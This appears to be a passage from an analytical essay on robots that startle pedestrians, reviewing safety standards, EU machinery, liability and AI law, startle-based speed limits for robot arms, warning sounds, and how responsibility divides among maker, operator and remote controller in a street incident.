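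Engineers usually start from safety standards rather than philosophical theories. These standards are mostly voluntary documents that set out agreed ways of making products. *Safety aspects* (2014), also known as Guide 51, is for the people who write them. It was published by ISO and IEC, two international standards bodies, which confirmed it in July 2025. It defines harm as injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. The 1999 definition, reproduced in the online vocabulary Electropedia, began with "physical injury". Without the word "physical", the definition can include mental injuries, but a passing fright is not an injury and usually does no damage to health.

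Fright fits the guide better as a cause of harm. A "hazardous event" is one that can cause harm, so a robot that startles someone on a ladder has caused a hazardous event even if the person does not fall. The guide also covers misuse that results from "readily predictable human behaviour", which surely includes owners chasing their friends with a robot.

Guide 51 defines safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable, and says that what is tolerable depends on "the current values of society". This definition has the same weakness as a default based on what usually happens, because a company could make frights tolerable just by making them common.

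Other standards cover particular kinds of robot. ISO's *Robots and robotic devices — Safety requirements for personal care robots* (2014) has clauses on hazards due to stress and to "lack of awareness of robots by humans". The second hazard resembles the street case, where the woman did not know the robot was there.

In *Who Owns the Robot?*, Axelsson, Cheong and colleagues (2025) asked 22 people about robots that coach users in well-being. The participants worried more about psychological and emotional safety than about physical injury, and the researchers thought the 2014 standard did not appear to address psychological and emotional safety. That seems too strong, because the standard has a clause on stress. The draft of the next edition, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots* (2024), has a separate clause on mental stress. In June 2026, ISO still listed the new edition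 as a final draft awaiting approval. The 2024 draft has no requirements for robots in road traffic and leaves some self-driving cargo carriers to another standard, so it may not cover every delivery robot.

The main standard for people who work beside robot arms is ISO's *Robotics* (2025), the new edition of ISO 10218. According to The Robot Report, it incorporates an earlier specification for robots that work alongside people. It does not apply in places open to the public, so it does not cover pedestrians there. It also excludes noise, on the grounds that noise is not generally a significant hazard of the robot alone.

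Humanoids do not yet have their own standard. In June 2026 a committee was reviewing an ISO draft for robots that balance themselves, *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*, but it covers only industrial environments. In *The Future of Humanoid Standards*, a presentation for the standards body ASTM, Prather argues that existing standards overlook "emotional influence" and people who have no training with the robot. The woman in the street case had no training because she was not using the robot.

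A fright most easily counts as harm under BS 8611, a British guide to the ethical design of robots. *Robot Accident Investigation* (2020) calls the 2016 edition almost certainly the world's first explicitly ethical standard in robotics. That edition's definition of ethical harm includes anything likely to compromise psychological well-being, which a fright does at least briefly. BSI, the British standards body, separates ethical harm from ordinary safety and tells consumers that the standard for personal care robots does not cover ethical issues. Harm is easier to define broadly in a guide, because a company can treat its recommendations as advice.

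Many robotics researchers would rather widen the definition of safety. *On Healthcare Robots* (2021) warns that focusing too much on physical safety implies that psychological harms don't matter. Hamad et al. (2023), in *A Concise Overview of Safety Aspects in Human-Robot Interaction*, propose separate physical and cognitive layers of safety, both of which a robot would have to satisfy at the same time.

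A safety check can cover psychological hazards without broadening the definition of harm. *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (2026) proposes a safety check for robots controlled by language models. It lists "psychological" as a type of hazard, with five levels of severity from negligible to critical, but follows an ISO standard in defining harm as actual injury or damage. A designer could record "may startle pedestrians" as a psychological hazard, but would then have to say what injury or damage might follow.

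### What European law covers

European law goes further than Guide 51 in one respect, by mentioning stress directly. *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation, sets requirements for how manufacturers design and build machines. *Ergonomics, Human Factors and Machinery*, from FEES, a federation of ergonomics societies, gives 20 January 2027 as the date the regulation takes effect, with some articles applying earlier. The consolidated text of 29 May 2026 lists one amendment, on goods needed in emergencies.

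The regulation requires manufacturers to prevent "psychological stress that may be caused by the interaction with the machinery" in a way that suits how people and machines share a space. This includes sharing it "without direct collaboration", which fairly describes a pedestrian and a delivery robot. But the requirement appears in a section on moving parts. "Stress" also suggests something that lasts longer than a moment of fright, so the requirement fits a robot that makes people nervous every evening better than one that startles somebody once.

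Workers have clearer protection. In the wording that Certifico reproduces, manufacturers must eliminate or minimise the "physical and psychological stress faced by the operator". The European Union's *Directive 2006/42/EC* (2006), which the new regulation replaces, defines operators as people who install, run, clean, repair or move a machine. A pedestrian is not an operator, and she is an "exposed person" only if she is somewhere the machine puts her health or safety at risk. If courts read the regulation the same way, a worker who knows where a robot arm stops will have stronger legal protection against stress than a pedestrian who does not know what the robot behind her will do.

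The Machinery Regulation also excludes specific equipment for fairgrounds and amusement parks, so it may not cover robots built for a haunted house. At demonstrations, companies may display machines that don't yet comply if they put up a sign saying so and take adequate measures to protect people, though a sign would have done little to warn a woman who was looking at her phone.

The new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) requires manufacturers to compensate people for damage from defective products, without proof of fault. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. It covers "medically recognised damage to psychological health", which could include a phobia caused by a defective robot. It excludes an ordinary fright, however intense, much as English negligence law did in the case of the couple in the hospital lift.

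The EU's AI Act also mentions psychological harm, but its most relevant rule bans manipulative AI that distorts people's decisions and causes, or is likely to cause, significant harm. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025. A robot that only startles someone has not manipulated her into a decision, and any harm it causes is rarely significant.

| Law | Relevant date | Psychological effect it mentions | Does it cover a passing fright? |
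|---|---|---|---|
| Machinery Regulation | 20 January 2027 | Stress from interaction with machinery | Possibly, as something to design against |
| Product Liability Directive | Products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 | Medically recognised damage | No |
| AI Act's ban on manipulation | 2 February 2025 | Significant harm through distorted decisions | Almost never |

Only the first of these might require a manufacturer to do something about passing frights, and it would not entitle the frightened person to money. Under the regulation, the European Commission decides which types of machine need stricter checks by considering how reversible a harm is, how many people it could affect and how often they are exposed. Officials might assess large numbers of frights in the same way. Frights are almost completely reversible, but a fleet of robots can cause thousands of them.

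### Slowing down near people

Engineers already have a method meant to keep robot arms from startling people. The *Expectable Motion Unit* slows an arm as it approaches a person, so that it moves more as the person expects. In the experiment behind it, participants answered a quiz on a tablet while an arm moved nearby. The arm then approached from the front at 0.25 to 1 metre a second and stopped 0 to 25 centimetres from the tablet. Two people watched videos of the participants for signs of startle or surprise, such as rapid blinks, jerking shoulders and a relieved smile a moment later.

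This gave the researchers a table of how often people reacted at each speed and distance. They chose 15% as the highest acceptable rate and set a speed limit that fell as the arm got closer. The speeds they went on to test fit a simple formula, where *v* is the limit in metres a second and *d* is the distance in metres:

*v* = 0.03 + 1.5*d*

The startle limit lets the arm move at 0.405 metres a second at 25 centimetres, but only 0.03 at zero. It does not apply beyond 30 centimetres. The robot also calculates an injury limit, a speed at which a collision would not injure anyone. It then uses the lowest of the startle limit, the injury limit and the speed the task calls for.

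In a test with 11 other people, signs of startle appeared in at most 13% of approaches that stopped 10 centimetres away or more. At 5 centimetres, one observer counted 14% and the other 19%. At zero, they counted 25% and 50%, although the arm was barely moving. The researchers describe this as success at five of the six distances, which is a little generous, since one observer's count at 5 centimetres was above the limit. Everyone in the test met the slowed arm, so the results can only be compared with those of the earlier experiment.

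A 15% limit would be far too high for a delivery fleet, because it would allow 9,000 frights a day across 60,000 daily meetings, instead of 60. The researchers also left each person's first approach, the most startling one, out of their table, and a pedestrian who finds a robot behind her is in the same position as someone on that first approach. The researchers suggest a higher limit for people who are watching the robot closely and a lower one for sleepy people. The lower limit should probably also apply to someone absorbed in her phone.

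Newer methods are meant to take more account of the person. *Real-Time Adaptive Industrial Robots* (2024) describes a prototype that adapts for comfort as well as physical safety. It argues that protective stops can prevent injury, but that preventing stress requires a robot to sense more about the person and the situation. *Integrating Perceptions* (2025) proposes a model of physical safety that includes people's own perceptions. These approaches seem promising for workers who spend all day beside the same machine, but less so for strangers who pass a delivery robot, which has only a few seconds to learn anything about them and mostly sees them from behind.

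### Measures for the street

A robot should come into view early and pass to one side, rather than follow the usual advice to approach from the front. People generally prefer a frontal approach, but in the experiment with the four-legged robot Spot they felt safer when it crossed their path than when it met them head-on in a narrow corridor. Neither finding shows how many startles this rule would prevent.

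The right distance is also uncertain. *Expectable Motion Unit* mentions an earlier study in which 40% of people were comfortable with a mechanical-looking robot less than 45 centimetres away, closer than most people let strangers come. This would be weak support for a company's claim that people don't mind robots nearby, because the other 60% may have minded, and the participants knew the robot was there. A robot can easily stay two metres from people on a wide pavement, but it may have to wait at the entrance to a narrow lane.

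Speed had only a small effect on how dangerous people thought Spot was, but a slower robot also gives people longer to notice it. If each delivery robot covers the last six metres before meeting someone at 1 metre a second instead of 2, it loses three seconds each time, or 15 minutes over 300 such meetings a day. That delay matters, but the company could avoid much of it by slowing the robot only when someone has not seen it.

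A robot that follows a pedestrian needs a rule about time as well as distance. Such a rule could be based on the prototype arm in *Preliminary Prototyping of Avoidance Behaviors Triggered by a User's Physical Approach* (Yonezawa, Yamazoe and colleagues, 2025), which acts as if it dislikes people coming too close. Its "dislike" builds up by the formula *s*<sub>*t*</sub> = *n*<sub>*t*</sub> + *c* × *s*<sub>*t*−1</sub>, where *n*<sub>*t*</sub> is the amount added at each moment and *c* is the share of the previous total that remains. When the total passes a limit, the arm retreats, pushes the person away or makes a striking movement.

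A delivery robot could use the same arithmetic to estimate the pedestrian's discomfort instead of its own. Suppose each second the robot spends behind her adds 1 unit to 90% of the previous total. The total after *t* seconds is 10 × (1 − 0.9<sup>*t*</sup>), which passes 6 in the ninth second. If the limit is 6, the robot should overtake or drop back at that point. Someone would have to find the right numbers by experiment, as Yonezawa and colleagues acknowledge of theirs.

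Their prototype also raises the problem of robots that unsettle people by design. They accept that being rejected by a robot might cause psychological harm and recommend telling users beforehand how it behaves. The owner can be warned, but a visitor who reaches past the robot may not have been. A designer who wants people to keep their distance should first try something milder, such as a light or a spoken request.

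Making a robot's purpose visible could shorten a fright. A pedestrian who turns round and sees a box with a supermarket's name on it can guess why it is there, but she would find it much harder to guess why a humanoid is standing there. She can read the label only after noticing the robot, though, so it may calm her without preventing the startle. The label would also have to be readable in the dark.

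### What a warning sound costs

Sound can warn someone who is facing the other way. A sudden beep is a bad choice because even a quiet sound can startle people if it is abrupt. A soft, continuous hum that gets louder as the robot approaches should be better, and would also help blind pedestrians. This recommendation is based on research into the startle reflex, not on tests of delivery robots. The robot arm in the *Expectable Motion Unit* experiment still startled people even though it was slightly audible.

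Everyone else on the street has to hear the sound too. If every robot in the fleet chimed at every meeting, there would be 60,000 chimes a day to prevent at most 60 frights. If all 60 were slight jumps, preventing them would save 360 units of well-being on the invented scale, or 0.006 units a chime. If the chimes also prevented falls at the rate supposed earlier, they would save 2,088 units, or about 0.035 a chime. That equals about two seconds of the wariness that made a woman's daily walk one unit a minute less pleasant. A chime that annoyed the people who heard it by more than that in total would do more damage than it prevented.

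This seems quite likely on a street with open bedroom windows. The company could greatly reduce the annoyance by sounding the chime only when a robot comes up behind someone who has not turned round. If that happened at one meeting in twenty, the robots would chime 3,000 times a day. If those chimes still prevented every fright, the level of annoyance per chime at which the policy stopped being worthwhile would be twenty times higher.

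Preventing injuries and preventing frights are separate design problems, and solving one may do nothing for the other. The Machinery Regulation requires manufacturers to reduce the risks from noise to the lowest level that technical progress allows. But a remote-controlled machine that could hit or crush people must either signal its movements or protect them in some other way. A manufacturer could meet the second requirement with sensors that reliably stop the robot, and so sell a silent machine that never touches anyone but repeatedly startles people.

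### Maker, operator and remote controller

Three parties can usually do something to prevent a fright. The maker designs the robot, the operator decides where and when to use it, and the remote controller, if there is one, steers it. One company may fill all three roles. Under the Machinery Regulation, a firm that builds robots and puts them into service for its own use counts as their manufacturer.

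It makes sense to give each duty to whoever can best carry it out. Only the maker can easily add a rear light or change how the robot slows down. The maker is also likely to hear about more frights than any one customer sees. The regulation requires instructions to warn about misuse "that experience has shown might occur" and, for autonomous mobile machines, to describe the intended travel and working areas. A maker that knows its robot alarms people in narrow lanes should therefore warn customers before they use it there.

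The operator knows the neighbourhood, or can find out. A manufacturer in another country can't know that a particular lane is dark or that older people use it to reach a bus stop. The operator also decides how many staff to send and how much time they have. If the schedule leaves no time to wait behind slow walkers, the operator can't blame only a remote controller who hurries. European countries may make their own rules to protect people while machines are in use, so a national rule about where robots may travel can add to the manufacturer's duties.

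The remote controller is responsible for what they can see and do from the controls. If the camera doesn't show a pedestrian close to the robot, the controller may not be to blame for failing to stop. But a controller who can't see what is in front of the robot shouldn't drive it into a busy lane. Under the regulation, a person at the controls must be able to make sure nobody is in a danger zone before a machine starts, or the machine must be unable to start while someone is there. If neither is possible, the machine must give a warning. A harmless robot may have no danger zone in this sense, so controllers need a separate rule about keeping the robot clear of people who haven't noticed it.

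Shared responsibility can produce the same puzzle as the robot and the barking dog. Suppose the maker fits a camera that cannot see a pedestrian at close range, and the controller is not watching the screen when the robot frightens her. Correcting either mistake alone would not have prevented the fright, because the inattentive controller would have missed her even with a better camera, and this camera would not have shown her to an attentive controller. But it would be absurd to conclude that neither did anything wrong, since the two mistakes together left her unprotected. Each should answer for their own mistake, and the other's mistake is no excuse.

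Records make it easier to find out who failed. For machines with self-evolving behaviour, the regulation requires control systems to be able to record data on certain safety-related decisions and to keep the data for a year. But the only purpose of the data is to show the authorities that the machine complies, so a frightened pedestrian may never see them. An operator who wants to be fair to her should keep a separate note of what happened and let her read it.

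### The street case again

The robot in the street case ran partly by remote control, with staff nearby, so all three parties had responsibilities, even though nobody meant any harm.

| Party | Before | During | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maker | Give the robot a soft sound and warn buyers about narrow lanes | Provide a clear view of its surroundings and an easy way to stop it | Collect reports of frights and improve the design |
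| Operator | Choose an open place and send someone ahead of the robot | Have a person speak to her and move the robot away | Help her, apologise and change the route |
| Remote controller | Check the view and keep well back from people who haven't noticed the robot | Stop, then withdraw slowly | Write down what happened and save any recording |

The most useful precaution would have been for a member of staff to walk a few steps ahead of the robot and say "excuse me". The woman would probably have looked up, seen a person and then the robot, and let them both past. This would have cost little and required no new sensor. The maker could not have arranged it from its factory, so the operator bears most of the responsibility for this fright. The maker's share depends on what it already knew about frights and what it had told the education centre.

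After she jumped, the priority was to keep the startle from turning into a longer fear. The controller should have stopped the robot at once and then backed it away slowly, because a sudden retreat could have made her jump again. Someone should have stepped between them and explained what the robot was. An explanation through the robot's loudspeaker might have been accurate, but hearing a strange machine start talking would not have reassured her much.

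Whichever verdict is correct, the head of the education centre did well to go with the woman to the hospital. She was also due an explanation of how the robot came to be behind her and what the centre would do differently. If she had to pay for a taxi or the hospital, the centre should have offered to reimburse her, since these are ordinary losses that resulted from its outing. It is less clear whether the centre also owed her payment for the fright itself. Feinberg's account gives little support for such a payment. The comparative accounts make it easier to justify but don't show that it is obligatory.

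The operator's duty to change the route is clearer. Before the first outing to that lane, he might reasonably have thought a child-sized robot standing still would bother nobody, but afterward he knew it could startle someone. If he had sent the robot back the following week with the same staff and instructions, and it had startled another woman, her complaint would have been much stronger than the first woman's.
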